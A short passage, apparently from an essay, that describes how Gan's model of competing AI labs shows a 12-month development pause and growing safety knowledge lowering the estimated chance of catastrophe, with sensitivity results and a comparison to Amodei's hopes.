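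The results also depend on how quickly safety knowledge grows. Gan sets that rate so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This is another judgment from the AI Futures Project's example. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. When Gan varied one assumption at a time, removing the prize first closed 69% to 96% of the gap. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is much closer to actual proposals. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and in this model one extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.
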